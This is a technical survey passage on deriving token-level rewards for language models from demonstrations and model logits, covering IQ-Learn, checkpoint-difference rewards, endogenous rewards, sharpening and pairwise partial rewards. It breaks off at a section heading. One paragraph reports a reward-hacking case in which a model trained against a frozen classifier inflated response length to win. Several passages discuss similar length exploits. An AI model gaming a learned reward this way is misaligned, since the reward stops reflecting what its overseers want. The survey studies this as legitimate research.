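where $V(s_{t+1})$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next prefix, or zero after the last token. The first term is the teacher-forcing loss. The second is a temporal-difference penalty, so called because it compares an estimate at one step with the estimate one step later. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back ordinary maximum likelihood. Garg and colleagues had already written down nearly the same loss for training on fixed data. What the later paper added was the reading of it as an extension of maximum likelihood, with a dial for the extra term, and the tests on language models.

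The penalty pulls the logit of the expert's token towards the log-sum-exp of the logits that follow it. Suppose a model has the teacher's logits from the previous section and the demonstration is A1. The logit of A is 2, and the logits after A are 3 and 0, whose log-sum-exp is 3.05. The reward is therefore −1.05 for A and 3 for the last token, and the squared rewards add up to about 10.1. Lowering both logits after A by 3 and both logits at the prompt by 1.95 brings this sum almost to zero without changing any probabilities.

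With one demonstration per prompt, a model that could set every logit separately would therefore satisfy the penalty without changing its output probabilities. Its logits would become meaningful, though. The value at each prefix would equal the negative log-probability of the rest of the demonstration, so logits would be higher where more unpredictable text remained.

If the same prompt has two demonstrations, the penalty can change what the model writes. The rewards for both texts can all be zero only if the model gives the texts the same probability, because each text's total reward is $V(x)$ plus its log-probability. The penalty therefore evens out the probabilities of whole demonstrated texts, whereas a standard entropy bonus evens out the choices at each token, whether or not those choices are sensible. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the greater diversity they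 observed. A real network also produces all its logits from shared weights, so the penalty can affect what the model writes even with one demonstration per prompt, though this effect is much harder to work out mathematically.

### Quality and diversity

The experiments used three sizes of T5, from about 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The T5 models were trained to summarise news articles (XSUM) and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8k). PaLM 2 was trained on GSM8k, another summarisation task (TLDR) and English-to-German translation with 285 million examples (WMT22). The baselines were maximum likelihood, maximum likelihood with an entropy bonus at each token, and GAIL. All the IQ-Learn models were first trained briefly with ordinary maximum likelihood.

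For T5, Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the gains in task scores as small but notable, and clearest in mathematics. The gain in diversity was larger, as measured by Self-BLEU, which is high when a model's outputs resemble one another. Adding an entropy bonus to maximum likelihood worked less well, because a stronger bonus badly reduced task scores. GAIL worked with T5 only when it started from a model already trained by maximum likelihood, and it was very hard to stabilise with PaLM 2.

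The penalty also helped when data were scarce. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, models trained with maximum likelihood overfitted and their scores fell during training, while the scores of the IQ-Learn models stayed steady.

The most detailed results are for translation, where maximum likelihood scored 32.34 BLEU on the test set. All seven non-zero values of $\lambda$ scored higher, between 33.69 and 35.68. The value that did best on the development set scored 34.63 on the test set, and even the weakest penalty, $\lambda = 0.05$, scored 34.84. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, but such a consistent improvement is unlikely to be luck unless the single baseline run was unusually poor.

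It is less clear that the link between prefixes produced the gain. The penalty also discourages large logits, which might reduce overfitting by itself. One could test this by setting the discount factor to zero, which removes the next prefix from the penalty and leaves only the square of the token's own logit. Garg and colleagues ran this test on a pole-balancing task and found that training became unstable without the link. Wulfmeier and colleagues do not report this test for text.

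### Fixed data or fresh samples

All the results above come from the offline version, which trains only on the demonstrations. The online version mixes in text that the model has just written and applies the penalty to that text too. Wulfmeier and colleagues timed both parts, in milliseconds per batch:

| Step | T5-Base | T5-Large | T5-XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
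| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling a batch of text | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

For T5-XL, an IQ-Learn update took 31% longer than a maximum likelihood update. With sampling included, it took about three times as long. The maximum likelihood batches were smaller, so the true gaps are somewhat narrower. The online version of T5-Base wrote considerably more varied solutions to the mathematics problems but solved hardly any more of them.

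This is a little surprising, since training on a model's own text is the obvious fix for exposure bias. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain it with a toy problem in which an agent walks along a row of squares and sometimes slips off. Online training raised the success rate by over 11% compared with offline training when the agent could climb back, but the difference was within the margin of error when it could not. Text generation resembles the second case because a model cannot delete a token. *SequenceMatch* (2023), an earlier use of imitation learning for language models, addressed this by adding a backspace action.

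The argument applies better to one-sentence summaries than to long reasoning, where a model can write that its last step was wrong and start again. The offline version also does not directly address exposure bias. Sun and van der Schaar point out that offline methods cannot explore behaviour missing from the demonstrations.

### What the extracted rewards track

In control tasks, researchers can compare a recovered reward with the true one. Garg and colleagues found correlations between the two from 0.67 on the video game Pong to 0.99 on a simulated hopping robot. Text has no true reward, so Wulfmeier and colleagues used task metrics instead. They sampled responses to the validation prompts, summed each response's token rewards, and computed the rank correlation between these totals and the metric. They did the same with rewards from the logits of a model trained by maximum likelihood.

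| Task | Metric | IQ-Learn, online | Maximum likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-Lsum | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| WMT22 | ChrF | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| GSM8k | Accuracy with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| GSM8k | Accuracy without calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

If the rewards and the metric followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.65 would mean that they order two randomly chosen summaries the same way about 73% of the time, and 0.43 would mean about 65%. In mathematics, if half the answers were right, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that a right answer received a higher reward than a wrong one about 60% of the time. So the summary reward is informative about ROUGE, but the mathematics reward would be a poor measure of whether an answer is right. Wulfmeier and colleagues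 attribute the low correlation in mathematics to the metric, which depends only on the final number in the solution.

The contrast with maximum likelihood is smaller than it looks. Ignoring any discounting, the total reward of a response is its log-probability plus $V(x)$, and maximum likelihood leaves $V(x)$ undetermined. Each prompt therefore adds its own arbitrary number to the total, which could hide a correlation across prompts even if the log-probability predicted quality well. IQ-Learn determines $V(x)$, so some of its advantage may come from removing this noise. The paper neither uses the log-probability alone as a baseline nor compares several responses to the same prompt, either of which would be a fairer test.

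More importantly for token rewards, the correlations concern only totals, so they are no evidence that the reward gives credit to the right words.

The metrics are also rather favourable to the method, because ROUGE and BLEU reward resemblance to the references, as the training did. The correlation is weakest for accuracy in mathematics, the only metric that doesn't depend on wording.

All the IQ-Learn figures also come from the online version. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that online data was important for consistent correlations, which makes sense because the offline penalty is never applied to prefixes that the model wrote. The offline version, which needs less compute, may therefore improve the model's writing without producing a reward that is very useful for judging new text.

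They also did not train a model on the extracted rewards, so the risk of reward hacking is unknown. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give an example of reward hacking with a different kind of learned reward, a classifier that separates demonstrations from model outputs using eight features of the whole response. When they froze the classifier and trained a model against it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because the classifier had learned to associate length with the expert. The trained model beat the original in 58.1% of decided comparisons judged by another language model. When they kept refitting the classifier to the model's latest outputs, length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%.

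### Later work

No later study seems to have repeated these experiments or tried the method on much larger models. Researchers have mostly returned to the adversarial approach that IQ-Learn was meant to replace. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model together with a critic that learns to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) learns a reward from 10,000 demonstrations by an expert agent, and the resulting policy scores 86.6%, compared with 63.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. These results support the idea that demonstrations contain more information than fine-tuning extracts, but they don't test the temporal-difference penalty.

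Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards at different levels of detail. They trained a critic on expert reasoning and on the model's own attempts, counting an attempt as good if its final answer matched the expert's. The best version beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and was usually the sparse one, which scored only the last token. On GSM8k with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 85.8% with the sparse reward, 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning, and 38.4% with the dense reward.

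Fanconi and colleagues averaged the token scores over each response and gave every token in it the same training signal, so the experiment did not test token rewards as a way to assign credit. The dense version failed because the average token score was a less accurate measure of a solution's quality than the score at its end, where the critic had the whole answer as input.

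## Token rewards from the supervised fine-tuning of large language models

Most developers fine-tune their models on demonstrations with the teacher-forcing loss. *Beyond Imitation*, by four researchers at Monash University, argues that this training already produces a usable token reward. The argument starts from the fact that IQ-Learn without a regulariser reduces to teacher forcing. If the argument is right, learning the reward requires neither a temporal-difference penalty nor an adversarial critic. The researchers then use the reward to train the fine-tuned model further.

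### The log-probability as a reward

If the fine-tuned model's logits are soft action values, with $\beta = 1$, the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

A token's log-probability is its reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the model's own value function, $V$. One can therefore use the log-probabilities directly as token rewards without computing $V$, which teacher forcing does not determine.

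As with IQ-Learn, the rewards for a whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$ add up to $V(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Since $V(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, the recovered reward ranks responses only by their probability under the fine-tuned model. The most likely complete text therefore gets the highest total reward, whereas the 2022 reward of Hao and colleagues is highest for the text produced by greedy decoding. These texts can differ. For example, a model might start with "Well" 60% of the time and then have ten equally likely ways to finish, and start with "No" 40% of the time and always finish in the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "Well" and produces a text with a probability of 6%, while the text that starts with "No" has a probability of 40%.

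The ranking also favours short texts. A log-probability is never positive, so an extra token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 75% totals about −58, while a curt reply with a one-in-a-million probability totals about −14 and so ranks higher. *Beyond Imitation* includes a small proof of this bias, which assumes that the token that ends the text is the most probable one at most of the prefixes the model reaches. The bias doesn't depend on this assumption, which the paper calls mild even though a model that met it would write very little.

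### Subtracting a half-trained checkpoint

To remove the bias, the Monash researchers subtract the log-probability under an earlier version of the same model:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model at the end of supervised fine-tuning and $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is a checkpoint, or saved copy, from halfway through. A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. For example, the reward is 0.18 if the token's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6, and −0.22 if it fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

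The training algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, freezes both models and trains a copy of the final one. The copy generates new responses to the prompts from the demonstrations, and every token receives the reward above. A basic, undiscounted REINFORCE update then credits each token with the total reward from that point on. The algorithm does not need the value network that many reinforcement learning systems train. Leaving out $V$ shifts each token's total by an amount that depends only on the prefix, so the average update stays the same.

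The paper illustrates the reward with a school mathematics problem. Eliza earns \$10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The correct answer computes her overtime pay as 5 × 1.2 × 10 = 60. The researchers changed this to 5 × 2.2 × 10 = 110 and carried the error into the final total. A fine-tuned Llama model gave the first "2" in "2.2" a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens changed little.

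This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. The phrase "1.2 times her regular rate" appears in the answer one sentence earlier, so the model only had to detect a copying error. The wrong totals that followed also received lower rewards than the correct ones. The paper counts this as a success, but 110 is the correct product of the numbers before it. A reward that located the mistake precisely would be lower only at the wrong digit.

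### Results on four base models

The main experiments used 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset that includes answers by other language models, and four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the fine-tuned model on three sets of prompts: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA. A tie counted as half a win. The baselines included SPIN and GSIL, two methods that learn from the contrast between the demonstrations and the model's own responses. This table averages the win rates over the three sets, in percent:

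| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN | 53.8 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| GSIL | 58.6 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 59.4 |
| Checkpoint reward, paid at the end | 59.7 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 62.7 |
| Checkpoint reward, paid at each token | 61.9 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Log-probability alone, paid at each token | 47.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

Dense-Path REINFORCE, in the fourth row, had the highest win rate in all 12 combinations of model and prompt set. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it scored 0.22 to 0.46 points higher than the fine-tuned models. It came first on three of the four models, and GSIL was slightly ahead on Gemma.

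The last row matters most for the theory because it uses the log-probability alone, which is the reward that the derivation supports. Training on this reward made the model worse than plain fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. The improvement depends on the checkpoint, which the derivation does not include.

The advantage of rewarding each token is harder to judge. As with the 2022 reward, giving the same total reward at the end leaves the average update unchanged, so any difference must come from noise in training. The gap is only 1.4 to 2.6 points on three models. Mistral's gap of 12.4 points looks more like a failed run of the end-only version, although all four models shared one set of training settings and Mistral may have needed different ones.

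In another test, putting the value terms back into the token reward lowered scores by 1.8 to 8.9 points, even though this change should also leave the average update unchanged. (The printed formula for this variant omits the checkpoint, but the experiment presumably kept it, because the scores are far above those of the log-probability alone.) Less noisy updates could well improve scores by a few points, but without repeated runs it is hard to distinguish this effect from chance.

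### Guarantees that do not cover the reward

One of the two mathematical guarantees in *Beyond Imitation* is that the error in a learned reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the error in the policy, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the regulariser curves. A squared penalty on rewards has a positive $\mu$. But the proof that fine-tuning is a form of IQ-Learn uses no such penalty, and the bound becomes infinite as $\mu$ goes to zero, so the guarantee does not apply to the reward in that proof.

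Another problem with the proof of this guarantee is that it assumes the model matches the expert exactly at the solution. The reward there must then be the one the regulariser penalises least, which for a squared penalty is zero for every token. But a policy with zero reward and only an entropy bonus would choose tokens at random, so it could not match the expert.

The other guarantee concerns further training. If training raises the total of the recovered reward by $m$, the true reward rises by at least

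$$m - 2H \max_{s,a} |r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)|,$$

where $H$ is the maximum length in tokens. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound subtracts 10, so it guarantees nothing until the recovered total has risen by more than 10. An error of 0.01 is also very optimistic. The maximum covers every possible prefix, and as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out, a model in training moves to prefixes further and further from the data, where a learned reward has to extrapolate. The checkpoint adds an error of its own. If it gives a token a probability of 1%, subtracting its log-probability moves the reward by 4.6 from the one the derivation supports. An error of that size would make the bound subtract about 4,600.

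Subtracting the checkpoint also changes what the best text is. The checkpoint's log-probability contains a reward as well as a shaping term, so the new reward is the difference between two models' rewards, plus shaping. Its total is

$$\sum_t \hat r(s_t, y_t) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is highest for the text whose probability grew by the largest factor. If one response stayed at 30% and another grew from 1% to 2%, the reward prefers the rare one.

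A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model can keep this in check. With weight $\lambda$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the better of two possible responses rose in probability from 50% at the checkpoint to 60% at the end of fine-tuning. At $\lambda = 1$, the best policy raises it to 69%. The reward extends the trend of the second half of training, which is a more natural explanation of why it works than the link to inverse reinforcement learning. But the Monash researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.00001, which makes the exponent 100,000. A policy that reached this optimum would almost always write the text with the largest ratio. The small learning rate and limited training presumably kept the models' output sensible.

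The best results came from a checkpoint about halfway through training, which fits this reading. Comparing the final model with an early checkpoint also captures what the model learned at the start, while a late checkpoint is too similar to the final model to give a clear direction. If the method mainly extends a trend, the obvious comparison is with more fine-tuning, which the paper does not include.

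### The pretrained model as a baseline

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, did compare their method with longer fine-tuning. Their reward has the same form, but they subtract the log-probability under the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, and give the whole difference as reward at the last token. They trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update and uses a network to predict values.

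They fine-tuned Mistral 7B for two passes over 326,000 demonstrations, then used prompts from a different dataset for reinforcement learning. The average score over tests of instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and conversation rose from 30.0 to 32.4. Fine-tuning for six passes instead of two reduced it to 24.2. With Llama 3 8B, one measure of instruction following rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, while PPO with a reward model trained on preferences reached 31.1%. More fine-tuning is therefore not a substitute for this method, though some of the gain may come from the extra prompts.

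Zhang and colleagues also tried paying the reward at each token, as in Dense-Path REINFORCE, and the responses grew longer and longer. They found that almost every token earned a non-negative reward, while the token that ends the text got no distinctive signal. The mathematics predicts this. When the fine-tuned model writes the text, the expected reward for its next token is

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(a \mid s)},$$

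where $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is never negative, so a model that carries on writing can expect to earn more. Subtracting a baseline therefore does not simply cancel the bias towards short texts and can replace it with a bias towards long ones. The effect should be weaker with a half-trained checkpoint, which is closer to the final model. This probably explains why paying at each token worked in one paper and failed in the other.

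Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by giving the whole reward at the end, and argue that this removed the incentive for length. It can't have removed the incentive entirely, because the total reward is the same. A more likely explanation is that their version of PPO weakens the link between a token and later rewards by 5% at each step, and uses predicted values to make up the difference. A reward 100 tokens away then has less than 1% of its full direct effect. Giving the reward at the end may just have made the model slower to exploit the same incentive.

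The conversation scores are consistent with this. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 for prompts from the second dataset. Reinforcement learning then raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.3% to 23.5%, but its length-corrected win rate went from 19.7% to 19.2%. Mistral showed the same pattern. Without the added demonstrations, both models improved even after the correction, so length does not explain all of the improvement. *Beyond Imitation* reports no length-corrected win rates, and some of its gains may also come from longer responses.

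### The endogenous reward

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) computes an endogenous reward directly from an existing model's logits, without a baseline. The reward for a token is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next prefix, which is the soft-Bellman reward from IQ-Learn.

They argue that any model trained to predict the next token contains a general-purpose reward model, which could replace those that developers now train on human preferences. They also claim to prove that reinforcement learning with this reward improves on the original model. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token at any prefix, the original model falls short of the expert by at most about $H^2\varepsilon$, and the model trained with reinforcement learning by at most about $H\varepsilon$.

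The theorem assumes that the expert follows the soft policy for the true reward. This makes more likely texts better by assumption, so concentrating on them unsurprisingly helps. The theorem also compares two upper bounds, which cannot establish that one policy is better than the other. Finally, $\varepsilon$ may be very large. If an expert would choose some absurd token once in a billion times and the model once in a million, $\varepsilon$ is already 6.9.

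The contrast between $H^2$ and $H$ also depends on how the shortfall is measured. In this theory, the expert maximizes the reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. If both are counted, the original model's shortfall is exactly its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert, which is at most $H\varepsilon$. The quadratic bound appears only when the bonus is left out.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied how the error of ordinary imitation grows with length for a given number of demonstrations. They assumed that the class of models being trained contains the expert. If the total reward has a fixed range, like a score from 0 to 1 for a finished answer, the error need not grow with length, provided the class of models is not too complex. If every token can earn up to 1 point, the error grows linearly for experts who always make the same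 choice in the same context, as long as the model uses the same parameters at every step. For experts who choose at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. These results show that quadratic growth is not a general property of teacher forcing, but they do not refute the theorem, whose expert chooses at random. In the paper's small experiments with text, the imitator's performance was largely independent of length.

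The main test of the endogenous reward was RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the source of the logits, the endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and three ways of asking the same Qwen model for a verdict scored between 44.2% and 64.6%. The category scores are more mixed:

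| Category | Endogenous reward | Best trained reward model in that category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 84.7 | 71.2 |
| Mathematics | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Code | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 95.7 |

The endogenous reward tied on average because of its large lead in chat. In mathematics and code, it did only slightly better than chance, though the trained models were not much better. The Qwen model had also already been trained on preferences, so the result doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produces a reward this accurate.

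A more basic problem with the test is that Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, whereas the theory concerns the plain sum of the token rewards. On RM-Bench, the weight fell by 7% with each token until it reached a floor of 3%, so the first 50 tokens of a 500-token response carry about half of the total weight. On another preference benchmark and in reinforcement learning, the weight fell by 5% per token with no floor, so the first 50 tokens carry more than 90%. The values of successive prefixes no longer cancel in a weighted sum, so the score depends partly on the overall level of the logits, which next-token training does not determine. The weighting probably helps by limiting the penalty for length, though Dense-Path REINFORCE worked best with no discount.

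One result that supports the idea is that a prompt can change the reward. Li and colleagues gave the model instructions for four fields, such as academic writing and entertainment, and tested each version on preferences from all four. Accuracy on each field's preferences was highest with that field's own instructions, between 63% and 77%. Instructions for entertainment lowered accuracy on academic preferences to 30%, so they mostly reversed the ranking. A conventional reward model would usually need retraining to change its preferences in this way.

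They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reward, which was computed by a frozen copy of the same model. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the published example, the original model drifts into Python code and generates made-up output for the program, while the trained model gives a clear solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from fewer such digressions rather than from better mathematics. A control run with an unrelated reward would have helped show how much the endogenous reward contributed.

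### What a model can gain from its own reward

Li and colleagues point out that repeating the process does not help, because the trained model is already optimal for its own reward. The same is true of the original model in the first round if training keeps the bonus for spreading out its choices, because the soft-Bellman reward is constructed so that the model is already optimal for it. Training can change the model only by removing the bonus or reducing its weight, which makes likely texts even more likely.

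Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. If the reward is the model's own log-probability and the penalty for drifting has weight $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, this squares every text's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The teacher model from the earlier calculation on the example tree writes A1, the best output, about 70% of the time. Sharpening raises this to 93%, and the average utility rises from 0.84 to 0.97. The tree's reference model usually follows A with the bad ending. If it starts with A half the time, it writes A2, the worst output, 40% of the time. Sharpening raises this to 54%, and the average utility falls from 0.375 to 0.27. The reward does not indicate whether sharpening is helping or harming the model.

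Sharpening cannot add information that the model lacks. Huang and colleagues argue that the benefit is computational, since computing the probability of a given response is easy but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one, which often beat greedy decoding. On competition mathematics, one small model's correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. This suggests that sharpening works best when there is one right answer and the errors are spread over many wrong ones. Open-ended writing has no single right answer, and the poor results for the log-probability alone in *Beyond Imitation* suggest that the most likely reply is often not a good one.

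In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticise the endogenous reward for favouring likely reasoning over sound reasoning. Their method samples several solutions, keeps those that pass a check at the end, and adds a shaping term that favours agreement with them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above endogenous-reward baselines. Shaping with a fixed potential cannot change which solution is best, so it cannot correct the preference for likely text. Their potential changes during training, however, and a second loss pulls the model's logits towards those of the solutions that passed. The check may well be the most important part, because it adds information that the likelihoods do not contain.

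The checkpoint reward does more than sharpen the fine-tuned model, because it draws on two models and the direction of change between them. Low sampling temperatures also sharpen the fine-tuned model, by making its token choices less random, so if Dense-Path REINFORCE had only sharpened the model, its advantage should have shrunk at those temperatures. On the LIMA prompts, its advantage was instead slightly smaller at temperature 1 than at lower temperatures. Other methods now use similar differences between models. SPRO, for example, rewards each token with the difference in log-probability between the model in training and a reference model, according to *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026).

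The direction of change still comes from the same demonstrations. If the second half of fine-tuning taught the model a factual error or a habit of padding its answers, the reward will reinforce that error or habit. Li and colleagues expect a similar problem with the endogenous reward, which could amplify biases the model learned from its training data. They suggest combining this reward with occasional feedback from people or rule-based checks.

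## Ranking next tokens by the best output they led to

Rewards that come from demonstrations, or from models trained on them, tend to reinforce the writers' habits. A utility that scores finished outputs can correct such a habit if its scores are passed down to the individual tokens responsible. In 2023, Lee and colleagues proposed pairwise partial rewards (PPR) as a way to do this. PPR only ranks tokens that could follow the same prefix, and only where the model's own outputs give some basis for ranking them. It doesn't try to measure how good the prefix is.

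### Comparing tokens after the same prefix

Lee and colleagues describe an earlier translation method by Bahdanau and colleagues that rewards each token with the increase in BLEU it produces, comparing each prefix with the complete reference translation. This is equivalent to adding shaping to the usual sparse reward, with the prefix's BLEU score as the potential, and it helped only slightly. Lee and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of finding a potential that suits every prefix. For instance, a translation that opens with different words from the reference scores low at first, even if it will turn out well.

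Ranking sibling tokens (those that follow the same prefix) is a more modest goal. If a method overestimates everything that follows a prefix by the same amount, the error cancels when it compares two siblings, and so does shaping. But the results can't be compared across prefixes, so PPR can teach a model which token to write next but doesn't provide a score for deciding which of several half-written drafts to drop.

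### From sampled outputs to a loss

During training, the model writes a set of outputs $S$ for each prompt by beam search, and the utility function scores each one. PPR merges outputs that begin alike into a prefix tree, in which each prefix appears once and the branches split where the outputs diverge. Every prefix gets the highest utility found below it:

$$\hat V(s) = \max \{\, u(y; x) : y \in S,\ y \text{ begins with } s \,\}.$$

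Wherever the tree branches, PPR compares the siblings. If token $a$ leads to a higher score than token $b$, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lambda - \log \pi(a \mid s) + \log \pi(b \mid s)\big).$$

This is a margin loss. It falls to zero once the better token's log-probability is ahead by the margin $\lambda$. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the better token has to be about 1.65 times as likely as the other. With $L_{\text{rank}}$ for the sum of these penalties over the tree, the full loss is

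$$L = -\log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x) - \log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + \gamma L_{\text{rank}},$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the human reference and $y_{\text{best}}$, the pseudo-reference, is the sampled output with the highest utility. The weight $\gamma$ was 10 in the main experiments. The two likelihood terms are useful because the ranking loss applies only to tokens in the tree, while the models choose from 30,000 to 50,000 possible tokens at every step.

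If the model samples all four outputs of the example tree, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6, so the loss favours A over B. It also favours A1 over A2 and B1 over B2. But the reference model follows A with the bad ending 80% of the time, so its average utility is 0.2 after A and 0.55 after B. Choosing A more often raises average utility only once the model has also learned to follow it with A1 often enough. PPR trains both choices at once, so this dependence may not matter much here, though it would matter for steering a model that stays fixed.

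PPR doesn't need strict rank preservation under truncation. A2 ranks below B1, but A ranks above B because A gets its score from A1. A method that gives each prefix the label of its own finished response would count A2's lower rank against A. PPR has this advantage only when several sampled outputs share the token. If each sibling has only one sampled output, the maximum is that output's utility, and PPR ranks the two tokens exactly as rank preservation under truncation would.

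### When the best output is missing

If the model had sampled A2 but not A1, A would score 0, B would score 0.6 or 0.5, and the ranking would reverse. This can easily happen. If A and B are equally likely as first tokens, the reference model gives A2 a probability of 40%, B1 and B2 25% each, and A1 only 10%. A beam search that keeps three outputs returns A2, B1 and B2 and misses A1, the best output. Training then makes A less likely, so the model may be even less likely to find A1 in the next round.

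Taking the maximum also favours tokens to which the model already gives high probability. If 15 of 16 outputs start with one token, the other starts with a different token, and the choice between them has no effect on quality, then each output is equally likely to be the best, so the more common token ranks higher 15 times out of 16. Outputs from a single beam search resemble one another, which should weaken this effect but probably doesn't remove it. Wider beams help with both problems, and PPR did better on development data with 32 beams than with 16.

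The positions of the branches matter too. *LEAF* (2026), a paper on training language models that take speech as input, considers the chance that two independently sampled outputs share their first $p$ tokens, which cannot rise as $p$ grows. The paper also constructs a case in which all outputs share an early prefix that carries no information about the reward, while a later, less common prefix determines it completely. In PPR, then, two long answers that first differ at the third word give one comparison, at that word, even if the mistake that separates them is at word 150. Beam search outputs usually share longer openings than independent samples do, and the most common length in one PPR experiment was 10 tokens, so the problem was probably mild there. It would be much worse for a long chain of reasoning.

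### Two ways to train on whole outputs

Lee and colleagues compared PPR with teacher forcing and with two methods that also learn from a utility but apply it to complete outputs. The older one is minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation models. It minimises the average loss over a sampled set of outputs,

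$$\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \Delta(y), \qquad Q(y) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha},$$

where $\Delta(y)$ can be the negative of any utility and $\alpha$ controls how far the weights favour the more probable outputs. In an example from the paper, three translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Moving most of the probability to the first translation, for 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, lowers the risk to −0.83.

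Minimum risk training uses average utility, so its first update can go in the opposite direction from PPR's. If $\alpha = 1$, the sample contains all four outputs of the example tree, and the first tokens are equally likely, the first update makes B more likely because B's average utility is 0.55 and A's is 0.2.

The more recent baseline comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*. They took BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned to summarise news, and compared its best and worst candidate summaries for each article. BART gave the better one a higher probability only 54.80% of the time, barely more than a coin flip. BRIO sorts the candidates by utility and trains the model to give them probabilities in the same order. With $f(y)$ for the log-probability of output $y$ divided by a power of its length, the penalty for candidates ranked $i$ and $j$, where $i$ is the better rank, is

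$$\max\big(0,\ f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j - i)\lambda\big).$$

BRIO adds this to the teacher-forcing loss, and it raised the figure of 54.80% to 79.63%.

A model can satisfy BRIO's ranking loss and still choose the wrong first token. Suppose it gives A1 a probability of 40%, B1 32%, B2 26% and A2 2%. The order is correct, and the gaps are large enough for the margin of 0.1 that Lee and colleagues used for BRIO. But the outputs starting with B have a combined probability of 58%, so greedy decoding begins with B and ends with B1. A search with two beams keeps both first tokens and finds A1. PPR's loss would penalise this model, because it requires A to be at least 1.65 times as likely as B.

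A loss on whole outputs does not determine how the total log-probability is divided among the tokens, and most divisions are useless for generating text one token at a time. This probably also explains why BRIO needs the teacher-forcing loss. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on the ranking loss alone can no longer generate text, though it is still good at choosing among summaries that another model wrote.

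### Beam search as a test

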